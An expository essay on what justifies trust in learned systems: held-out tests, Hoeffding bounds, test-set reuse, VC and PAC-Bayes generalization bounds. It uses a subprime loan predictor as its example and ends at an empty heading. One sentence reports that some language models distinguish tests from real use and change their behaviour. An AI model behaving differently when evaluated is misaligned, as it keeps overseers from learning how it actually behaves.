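# Provable guarantees and simple statistical models as grounds for trust in machine learning

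## What it takes to justify trust in a learned system

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour an algorithm fitted to data. Examples include spam filters, credit scores, medical image classifiers and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because no person wrote the system's rules, nobody can defend it by giving the reason for each rule, and the people who build and use such systems have needed other grounds for relying on them. The two main grounds have been provable guarantees and simple models. A guarantee is a theorem that the system's errors stay within a stated limit if stated assumptions hold. The theory behind many of these theorems goes back to Soviet mathematicians of the 1960s, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan recount in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. A simple model is one that a person can read in full and judge whether it makes sense.

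Large language models have far too many parameters for a person to read, and most classical theorems give no useful limit on the models' errors. Some critics conclude that trust in these models lacks a justification that trust in earlier systems had.

### A loan-default predictor

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, built a model to predict which borrowers would default, using records of American subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2000. Each record listed the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the interest rate, whether that rate was fixed or adjustable, whether early repayment carried a penalty, and whether the borrower had documented a job, income and assets. It also showed whether the borrower defaulted within two years.

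The predictor is a logistic regression. It multiplies each fact by a number, called a coefficient, adds the results into a score s, and converts the score into a probability of default, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −2 gives about 12%. Rajan and colleagues let every coefficient differ between loans with full documentation and loans without it, so the whole model consists of fourteen numbers.

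People chose the form of the calculation, and an algorithm searched for the numbers, a process called fitting. Fitting requires a loss, which measures how bad a single prediction was. For logistic regression, the standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. Suppose the model put the risk of default at 10%. The loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.1, if the borrower repaid, and −ln 0.1, about 2.3, if the borrower defaulted. The algorithm looks for the coefficients that minimize the training error, which is the average loss over the old loans.

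But the lender already knows how the old loans ended and needs to know the error on new data, meaning the average loss over an endless stream of further loans from the same source. Nobody can compute this error exactly, because nobody has the endless stream. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning warns that a low training error alone does not certify a low error on new data. A program that simply stored every old loan and looked up the outcome would have a training error of zero but could not make a useful prediction about a new applicant. The textbook compares this to a student who memorizes past exam papers. A model with fourteen coefficients cannot store the outcomes of more than 100,000 loans, so if it fits them well, it has probably captured a real pattern. A large neural network has no such limit, and Grote and colleagues note that it will fit pure noise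 closely and then fail on the next sample. The usual remedy is a held-out test, in which the builder sets some examples aside before fitting and measures the error on those.

### Trust and justified reliance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing trusted. It also distinguishes trust from mere reliance. People rely on alarm clocks, for example, but are disappointed rather than betrayed when one breaks. Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some extra factor, such as an expectation of goodwill. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues on such grounds that people can rely on AI but cannot, properly speaking, trust it.

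In the debate over machine learning, "trust" nearly always means reliance of the kind people place in an alarm clock. The question is whether that reliance is justified, meaning that the user has good evidence that the system will do what the user needs. Because good evidence can mislead, a lender may be justified in relying on a predictor that then fails. If a lender has no such evidence, relying on a predictor is unjustified even if it happens to work.

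*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust by whether the user's trust would change if the system were made worse at its task. Someone who trusts a program for its polished interface would still trust it if it got worse, because the interface would look just as good, so that trust is unwarranted even if the program is excellent.

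In practice, people's trust in a system does not always match its reliability. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people a language model's answers to quiz and exam questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. People's judgements improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to express doubt where the model's internal probabilities were low. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are long out of date, but the finding concerns the readers, who had little besides the prose to go on.

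### Four things a user may want assured

"Can I rely on it?" is at least four questions, and evidence that settles one may leave the others untouched.

A lender with ten thousand loans mostly wants **low average error**. It can tolerate individual mistakes, provided there are not too many. Tests and most statistical theorems address this kind of assurance.

An applicant wants **a correct answer in this case**. Suppose a predictor is right about 95 applicants in every 100, and the five it gets wrong are the only five who are self-employed. The lender's 95% figure is accurate, but it is worthless to a self-employed applicant. Conversely, Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time overall, but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation reveals. A user who knows the pattern can rely on the model in the cases where it does well. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*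 (2026) observes that research on decision aids mostly explains how users come to trust a system, and leaves open how to evaluate whether a particular recommendation deserves that trust.

Sometimes a single failure is intolerable, so the user wants **no failure on any input**. That requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. For the loan predictor, it might be that a higher credit score, with everything else unchanged, never raises the predicted risk. In a logistic regression, the sign of the credit score's coefficient shows whether this holds for every possible applicant, and it does hold in the model of Rajan and colleagues for both kinds of loan. The model could still be badly wrong about how many people default. Testing cannot prove that a neural network that takes in photographs or text meets a specification of this sort, because there are too many possible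 inputs to try. Low average error does not prove it either. Grote and colleagues describe deliberate changes to an input that are too slight for a person to notice but cause grave mistakes.

Finally, justified trust requires **pursuit of the right goal**. The loan predictor's target is default within two years, but a bank that wants sound lending also cares about defaults in the third year. A regulator cares about fair treatment, which has several formal measures that no system can satisfy all at once. A language model may also behave well only when it is being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the International AI Safety Report, reports that some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

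### The form of a justification

Every justification for relying on a learned system, whether a theorem or a test, starts from assumptions and uses a proof or an observation to reach a conclusion. That conclusion nearly always falls short of what the user wants to know.

Slides from Aalto University (2026) rank the middle step by strength, from empirical ("we tested it") through statistical (it holds with some probability) to formal (it provably holds). A stronger middle step does not strengthen weak assumptions or close the gap.

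The most common assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is drawn separately from the same unchanging source. If a recession ruins many borrowers at once, their outcomes are not independent. If there is a change in who applies for loans, or in how lenders choose among applicants, the data are no longer identically distributed. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to fit or test a system and the data it receives in use.

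Rajan and colleagues' study has both a justification of this form and its failure. As a check on their method, they fitted a model to low-documentation loans from the late 1990s and used it to predict defaults on similar loans issued in 1999 and 2000. The average error was close to zero. If later loans come from the same source as earlier ones, the conclusion is that the predicted default rate will be about right. (Only the rate: errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so the result gives much less comfort about any one borrower.)

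Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years. The main model, fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000, underpredicted that rate by 7.8 percentage points, or more than half. House prices had not yet fallen far enough to explain the error. The study's explanation is that lenders were increasingly selling their loans to investors, and so had less reason to find out things that forms don't record, such as whether a borrower's job was at risk. Borrowers with the same credit score were now, on average, worse risks than before, so the relation described by the model's fourteen coefficients had changed.

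Using a predictor can itself cause such a change. Another chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives the example of a lender who finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender bases decisions on footwear, all the applicants wear Oxfords, and footwear no longer predicts who will repay. The chapter adds that learning a dependable predictor is impossible without some assumption about how the old data relate to the new, so anyone justifying trust in a predictor has to make such an assumption, though they can choose which one.

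Justifications that rest on reading a model have the same parts. An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow, like the loan predictor or a short scorecard. A model is opaque if a person can run and copy its calculation but not follow it, as with a large neural network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likens an opaque model's predictions to an oracle's, which may repeatedly come true but come without reasons that anyone could weigh. Reading a model supplies reasons, but the justification assumes that the reader can recognize good ones. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a layperson gains little from reading even a very small model of an expert task, because they don't know what the calculation should be. Even for a reader who does know, a calculation that looks sensible may not give right answers.

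### Large language models and the argument against trusting them

Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, describes a large language model as a very large neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, roughly the next word. The basic training resembles the fitting of the loan predictor. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and an algorithm again adjusts the model's numbers to lower the average loss. Developers then train the model further to give useful answers.

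A language model differs from the loan predictor in size and scope. It contains billions of numbers instead of fourteen, and *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) still classes such models as black boxes, whose inner workings people do not understand. Its output is free text, such as a diagnosis, a computer program or a poem, and often no record exists to show whether it was right. The loan predictor has one task and a fairly definite population of applicants, while users can ask a language model whatever they like. Grote and colleagues ask how anyone could estimate a language model's performance precisely without clear bounds on its use, or test it on unseen data when it was trained on nearly the whole internet.

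From here it is a short way to the conclusion that nobody should trust such systems. A policy report from the New Lines Institute (2026) goes there in one sentence: complex machine-learning models "do not provide guarantees on their performance; they are unreliable." An opinion piece, Communications of the ACM's *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, answers its own question with "Not likely." But a system can lack a guarantee and still work, so the inference needs more steps than the sentence has. Written out, it runs:

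1. Theorems about their errors, or models simple enough to read, justified trust in earlier learned systems.
2. Large language models have neither.
3. Nothing else does the job.

Therefore, trust in large language models is unjustified.

The conclusion follows from (2) and (3) alone. Premise (1) is included to make (3) believable and to show that real systems have met the standard. The argument also leaves open which of the four assurances "trust" refers to, and a premise may be true for one assurance but false for another, such as average error and the right goal.

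All three premises are open to dispute. Against (1), Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", splitting data into a training part and a testing part. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) finds that new methods are accepted largely because they beat the best previous score on a shared test. If the field has always worked this way, theorems and readable models may have contributed less to trust than (1) implies. Researchers have argued openly about this at least since a 2017 speech that compared machine learning to alchemy.

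An opponent of (2) can point to theorems that treat the system as a black box and so apply regardless of its size. They can also point to the young research programme that tries to trace the mechanisms inside large networks.

Shen's *Trust in AI* (2022) takes the extreme opposite view to (3), arguing that interaction with the black box is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability is neither. Some philosophers likewise hold that a record of correct outputs can justify relying on a system that nobody understands. Defenders of (3) can reply with cases like those in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), which examines failures that had legal, medical and employment consequences and that accuracy figures and safety scores only partly captured.

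## Held-out tests and what they prove

Testing a model on held-out data also proves something about it, because a theorem applies to the test whatever the model is, even if nobody can interpret it.

### The theorem behind the test

Suppose a lender has finished fitting a default predictor and will not change it again. The lender runs it on m held-out loans, and scores each prediction 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average score is the measured error rate, and the true error rate is the same average over new loans without end. Hoeffding's inequality, which Schmidt (2025), in *Testing for Overfitting*, uses to explain why held-out tests work, limits the probability that the two rates differ by more than a margin ε:

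P(|measured error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²m)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2m). With 10,000 test loans the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the predictor got 8% of those loans wrong, the lender can conclude with 95% confidence that its true error rate lies between 6.6% and 9.4%. The 95% refers to the random draw of test loans. On average, at most one test set in twenty would give an error rate that differs from the true rate by more than the margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many loans.

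The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or design, so it applies equally to a regression with fourteen coefficients and a network with billions of parameters. Once the model is fixed, each test case is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with some unknown probability, and the inequality is a fact about averages of such tosses.

The same reasoning fails on the training data. As Schmidt explains, different training data would have produced a different model, so the model depends on the cases that would be used to test it. The builder has to finalize the model before drawing the test cases. Those cases must also be i.i.d. and come from the same source as the cases the model will be used on.

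Even when both conditions hold, the theorem covers only average error and guarantees nothing about any single applicant. The lender could test self-employed applicants separately, but if the test set contains only 500 of them, the margin for that group is about 6 points.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

A margin of 1.4 points is too wide for a system that must almost never fail. If a test finds no failures, a different calculation gives a much tighter limit. A system that fails each trial with probability p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.03%.

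By the same rule, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They do not think this is excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a critical system with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once. Showing by testing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

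In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system whose allowed probability of failure on a ten-hour mission is 10⁻⁹. The expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Even then, a single failure is too little to base an estimate on.

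Engineers have tried to shorten the wait by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system debugged this way. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

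Another option is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a month could meet their target after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A loan predictor is closer to this case than a flight controller is. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must also determine whether each answer was right. For the loan predictor, that means waiting two years to see whether each of billions of borrowers defaults. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the engineers behind IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommend statistical testing for the most critical software while accepting that it can hardly demonstrate reliability at this level.

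### Using the same test set again

Builders seldom test just one model. Suppose a team prepares a million models in advance and runs them all on the same 10,000 cases. Any one score is probably accurate, but luck may have raised the best score considerably. The remedy is the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one mishap is no greater than the sum of the probabilities of each. Multiplying the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality by a million and solving again gives a margin of about 3 points, which holds for all the models at once. The margin only slightly more than doubles because the number of models enters the formula through its logarithm.

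This works only if the team completes its list before seeing any scores. In practice, teams look at a score, adjust the model and try again, which is called adaptive choice. The union bound then has to cover every model the team would have tried after any possible sequence of results. If the team learns only whether each new model beat the previous best, there are 2^k possible sequences after k rounds, and each may lead to a different model. With 10,000 test cases, the margin grows to about 6 points after 100 rounds and about 19 points after 1,000.

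*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) restates a known worst-case result about reusing a test set. When a problem has two possible answers, anyone who sees the accuracy of k adaptively chosen models on n test cases can build a model whose test score is too high by order √(k/n). The paper also proves that the worst case is milder when there are many possible answers.

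*Guilt Free Data Reuse* (2015), by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, uses a simulation to show how an ordinary procedure can make a held-out test misleading. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. Each case had 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out cases. Each chosen attribute correlated slightly with the held-out labels by chance, and combining 500 of these chance correlations inflated the score.

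Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a "reusable holdout". The analyst may do anything with the training data but can reach the held-out data only through a program, which compares a model's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program returns only the training score. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores.

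The mathematics comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that barely change when any one person's record changes. If the answers barely depend on any single test case, an analyst cannot use them to tailor a model to the test cases. The number of questions the program can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst does not overfit the training data too often. In the simulation, the program removed the false 63%, and in a second simulation with 20 informative attributes, it still let the analyst find a good classifier.

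### Rebuilding two famous test sets

Machine learning researchers mostly put their test sets on the internet and reused them, although Hardt writes that under statistical theory they should have been locked away. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, was central to image recognition research for most of the 2010s. Researchers adapted their models to earlier results on the same test sets, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer guaranteed any of the scores.

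Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked the scores by rebuilding both test sets. They took 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Two of the researchers labelled the CIFAR-10 images, a job students had done for the first version. For ImageNet, the team hired workers on the same online platform used for the original. Then they ran a decade's worth of published models on the new images.

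Every model was less accurate on the new test images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance could account for only about one point of the drop. Either the models had adapted to the old test images, or the new images were different in some way.

The newest models had the most opportunity to fit the old test set, yet their advantage over older models grew on fresh images. Adaptation should have shrunk it. On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while that of a method predating modern neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each percentage point gained on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new one, and for ImageNet the figure was 1.1. Counted in errors, the best CIFAR-10 model looks less robust than the older method, since its errors nearly tripled and the older method's did not quite double. The ranking of the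 models hardly changed on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

That left the images. In the ImageNet labelling task, workers looked at a grid of photographs and picked out those that showed, for example, a particular breed of dog. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who picked each photograph and used these shares to assemble three versions of the new test set from the same pool. They removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

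| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who picked each image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set's shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from images with a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Those with the highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of the labelling procedure thus moved average accuracy by 14 points, ten times the margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a test set of this size. This was about the mildest distribution shift one could arrange, but the inequality does not cover it. The inequality applies only to images drawn from the same source as the original test set, and nobody could specify that source well enough to draw from it again, even with the original instructions.

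The experiment could not rule out every kind of adaptation. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the test set might have inflated all the scores by the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Testing for that requires a second test set from exactly the same source. Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions, has such sets. Its public leaderboard ranks entries on one part of the test data throughout a competition, and a final ranking on a hidden part, used only once, decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and reports little evidence of substantial overfitting.

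Reuse may have done so little harm for several reasons. Researchers may respond only to scores that beat the previous best, so most scores don't affect what they try next. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) emphasizes, so a thousand of them offer far fewer than a thousand chances to get lucky. A theorem by Feldman and colleagues shows that having many classes helps too. Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour one explanation over another. The evidence that reuse is safe therefore depends on how people have behaved, and reuse could become unsafe if they behaved differently.

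### The disagreement over current practice

Some critics think leaderboards encourage P-hacking, which means running many analyses and reporting only the statistically significant ones. The philosopher of statistics Mayo (2025) describes a conference exchange about this in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*. She holds that a claim lacks warrant if little has been done that would have exposed its flaws. The philosopher Ben Jantzen argued that leaderboards fail this standard, because competitors can climb them without getting better at predicting unseen data. Mayo replied that competitions have safeguards such as hidden test data and limits on submissions, and she writes that she is "not yet convinced" by the comparison with P-hacking. Recht, who was also there, was not worried. By her account, his formal analysis implies that such climbing should be possible,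 but he does not see it happen and admits he has no idea why.

Mayo also noticed that the Kaggle study often found statistically significant differences between public and hidden accuracy. These differences are compatible with the study's conclusion, since a large enough test set makes even a trivial difference significant, and she acknowledges that they may be small.

The evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle favors Recht's side of the argument about public competitions. In a comment on Mayo's post, the statistician Christian Hennig says the bigger problem is researchers who test their own new method on data they chose, after tuning it carefully and hardly tuning its rivals. He has reviewed many such papers. The comparison to P-hacking fits this practice better than it fits public competitions, since there is no hidden test set to catch the bias.

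Part of the disagreement is about terminology. According to the blog post *train test split* (2025), Recht distinguishes between the ordinary chance error of a test, the harm done by looking at the test too often, and failure on data that differ from the test data. He would probably not call the 11-point drop in ImageNet accuracy overfitting, though the name may not matter to a user who loses that accuracy.

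Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, think the whole practice of held-out testing needs replacing. Their main objection is that a held-out test can't support general conclusions because the distribution may shift. They add that a test usually evaluates one model fitted to one sample, when another sample would have produced a different model. This second point matters to a bank that refits its predictor every month, but much less to someone deciding whether to rely on one finished model, which is the case Hoeffding's inequality covers.

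In their alternative, the researcher first lists every population that might have produced the data and every population the predictor might face. For each combination, the researcher computes a method's regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best possible choice in those circumstances. One reasonable policy is to pick the method whose largest regret is smallest. The computation is often hard, and the answer depends on the list. A lender using this approach in 2000 would have been protected against the failure that Rajan and colleagues documented only if the list had included a future in which lenders stopped checking whether borrowers' jobs were secure. The method does require the researcher to write down the assumption about which populations are possible, so that others can dispute it.

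Hardt accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks but still thinks they worked in a limited sense. Model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, although accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that is similar in size to ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs from scratch on ImageNot, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

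A researcher can use a stable ranking to choose between two designs, but a lender or a hospital needs to know how often the chosen system will be wrong, since the best of ten systems may still be wrong too often. To find out, they need a test on cases from their own population, which no public benchmark provides. Even the rankings are stable only when all the models learned from the same data, according to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025). Hardt points out that outsiders neither know nor control what is in a language model's training data.

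## Generalization bounds based on simplicity

A builder who holds out examples for testing can't also use them to fit the model. A generalization bound requires no held-out examples. It is a theorem that limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The builder adds the margin from the theorem to the training error to get an upper limit on the true error. The margin is small if the model is simple, but "simple" here has a technical meaning that has little to do with whether a person can understand the model.

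### A bound for a finite list of models

Hoeffding's inequality, the theorem behind held-out tests, fails on training data because the model is chosen to fit those data. We can solve this by making the inequality hold for every model that could have been chosen. Suppose a lender lists N models before seeing any loans, and one of them will be chosen by fitting.

1. Take any single model on the list. The lender wrote it down before drawing the m training loans, so for this one model those loans are as good as a held-out test. The probability that its training error and true error differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²m).
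2. By the union bound, the probability that this happens to at least one of the N models is at most N times as large, or 2Ne^(−2ε²m).
3. Set this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the lender will accept, and solve for ε. The margin is ε = √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).
4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the margin now holds for all N models at once. It therefore holds for the one that fitting picks, however the algorithm searches.

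Computers store numbers with limited precision, so even a regression comes from a finite list of possible models. If each of the loan predictor's fourteen coefficients takes 16 bits, the model takes 224 bits and the list has 2²²⁴ entries, a number whose natural logarithm is only about 155. With 100,000 training loans and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.8 percentage points. For a neural network with a million 16-bit parameters, the same formula gives a margin of 745 points. Such a bound is called vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 100%. As a rule of thumb, the bound becomes vacuous once the model has about three bits for every training example.

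The only property of the list that enters the formula is its length. If the lender has a list of a thousand large neural networks that other people trained earlier on other data, and picks the one that does best on the 100,000 loans, the margin is 0.7 points, a quarter of the margin for the regression that anyone can read. The theorem therefore gives a smaller margin when there are fewer candidates, regardless of how readable they are.

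### VC dimension

If the coefficients can be any real numbers, the list is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, two of the Soviet mathematicians who founded the theory, solved this by counting the different ways the models can label a set of examples, instead of counting the models.

A class of models shatters a set of examples if, for every way of labelling them, some model in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter. For example, a lender might use the rule "predict default if the credit score is below a cutoff" and choose the cutoff. The lender can give any single borrower either label by moving the cutoff, but if two borrowers have different scores, no cutoff marks the higher scorer as a default and the lower scorer as safe. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 1. For the regression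 with fourteen coefficients, it is at most 14.

Shattering matters because a class that shatters the training set can fit any labels on it perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the labels contain a pattern.

*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) sets out the central result, the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. If a class of models has finite VC dimension, then with enough i.i.d. examples the training error of every model in the class is probably close to its true error, whatever distribution the examples come from. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension, and no such guarantee is possible if that dimension is infinite.

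The VC dimension often rises with the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. Sine curves of the form sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, yet the class has infinite VC dimension, because with a suitably large α the sign of the curve can match any labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

### No free lunch, and what the theory justifies

A small class makes the margin small, but it may not contain a good rule. If every rule in the class predicts badly, the fitted rule will too.

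The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no algorithm can avoid this problem. Suppose an algorithm has to predict whether an applicant unlike anyone in its training data will repay. The data are compatible with a world where such applicants repay and with one where they default, and any prediction will be wrong in one of them. More generally, for every learning algorithm there is some source of data on which it will probably do badly, although another algorithm would do well. An algorithm does well only if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data.

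The computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued in 1999 that the theory cannot support Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. The theorems apply if someone chose a small class in advance and one of its members turned out to fit the data, but they don't show which small class to choose.

Sterkenburg accepts this and still finds a limited justification. He points out that nobody begins a real problem knowing nothing. A lender already believes that income and past repayment matter and that the applicant's star sign does not. To get a guarantee that fitting will find nearly the best model in the class, the lender has to express those beliefs as a class with a low VC dimension, and the lower it is, the stronger the guarantee. The argument favours simplicity only as far as the lender's beliefs allow, so a lender who believes that risk depends on a complicated mixture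 of circumstances gains nothing by choosing a simpler class that contradicts this belief. Sterkenburg also stresses, as Judea Pearl had noticed in 1978, that this simplicity is a property of classes and not of individual models. An arbitrary collection of complicated rules gets the same bound as an equally large collection of short ones.

This dependence on prior beliefs matters less once the model is trained and someone must decide whether to rely on it. If the lender chose a bad class, the lender will see a high training error. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out guaranteeing a low training error before anyone has seen data, but the bound computed afterwards still holds, because it requires only i.i.d. data and a class chosen in advance.

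### Networks that can memorize noise

This theory stopped matching practice with deep neural networks. Zhang, Bengio, Hardt, Recht and Vinyals (2017) trained standard networks on the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then replaced the labels with random ones and trained again. According to the summary in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017), the training error fell to about zero in both cases, and the random labels took only slightly longer to learn.

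Dziugaite and Roy ran a small version of this experiment. They trained a network with about 470,000 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9. With the true labels, its error was 0.1% on the training images and 1.8% on test images. With labels chosen by coin flip, a network of the same design had an error of 0.7% on the training images and 50.8% on test images, no better than guessing.

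Any bound that uses only the class of models, the number of examples and the training error must give nearly the same limit for both networks, because these are practically the same for both. The limit has to be around 50% or higher to be true of the network trained on coin flips, which makes it useless for the network that works. The VC figures are even worse. There were 55,000 training images, while the best available upper limit on the VC dimension was 26 million for this design and 187 million for a larger one.

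One response was to base the bounds on the size of a network's weights instead of their number. These norm-based bounds have not helped much in practice. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed a recent one for two ordinary image classifiers. The upper bound on the error rate was about 3 × 10⁸ percent for handwritten digits and 4 × 10²¹ percent for CIFAR-10, though an error rate can never exceed 100 percent.

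Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued that more careful calculation would not fix the problem. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, they constructed cases where a trained model has very low true error, yet for nearly every training set there is another, equally typical set of examples on which that same model is almost always wrong. A bound that requires training error and true error to agree across a whole class of models has to cover these pairs of model and dataset, so it is almost vacuous even if the class contains only the models that training would produce.

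### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The repair begins with a small change to the derivation for finite lists, where the lender divided the acceptable risk of failure δ equally among the N models. The lender can instead give each model h its own share P(h), as long as the lender fixes the shares before seeing the data and they add up to no more than 1. The margin for model h becomes √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2m), which is smaller for models with larger shares.

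A compression bound sets each model's share by the length of its description. The builder fixes a code for describing models, and a model that takes C bits to describe gets a share of about 2^(−C), so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69C. The class of models can be as rich as the builder likes, and even a network with a million parameters may have a useful bound if the fitted network happens to have a short description.

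PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds extend the idea to models that contain randomness. Dziugaite and Roy used one to get the first useful bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. They added random noise to every weight of a trained network, drawing fresh noise for each prediction, and then adjusted the weights and the amount of noise to make the bound as small as possible. A weight that can vary a lot without harming the predictions doesn't need to be specified precisely, so it carries little information. The penalty depends on the total information, measured by how far the distribution of noisy weights is from P, a distribution fixed in advance. P serves as a Bayesian prior, but it doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs.

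For six designs trained on true labels, the bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%, while the noisy networks' measured error was about 3%. For the network trained on coin-flip labels, the information measure was 39 times as large as for the same design trained on true labels, and the bound was vacuous. Unlike a VC bound, this bound distinguishes between a network that learned and one that memorized.

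Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, adapted Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech by searching for a good prompt, in this case a question to put in front of each comment. The question is the "model", and its share P(h) is the probability that a language model gives to its wording. The short question "Is this hate speech?" had a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 11.2% and, at 90% confidence, a bound of 46.8%. The search also produced a long question that listed criteria such as race, religion and intent to cause harm. It did better on the training examples, with an error of 8.7%, but worse on the test, with 14.1%, and its bound was 163%. The long question's figures come from fewer examples, and adjusting for this lowers its bound to 95%, still about twice the short question's.

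Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first useful bounds for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with an upper limit, but the usual loss for text, a negative logarithm, has none. They therefore mixed a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction, which keeps each probability above a fixed minimum. They also restricted training so that they could compress the trained model severely. The method worked for models with nearly a billion parameters, and larger models were more compressible than smaller ones and had better bounds. These bounds limit the average loss in predicting text from the same source as the training text. A model can predict such text well and still give false answers, because much of what people write is false.

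### A guarantee for a language model trained to solve problems

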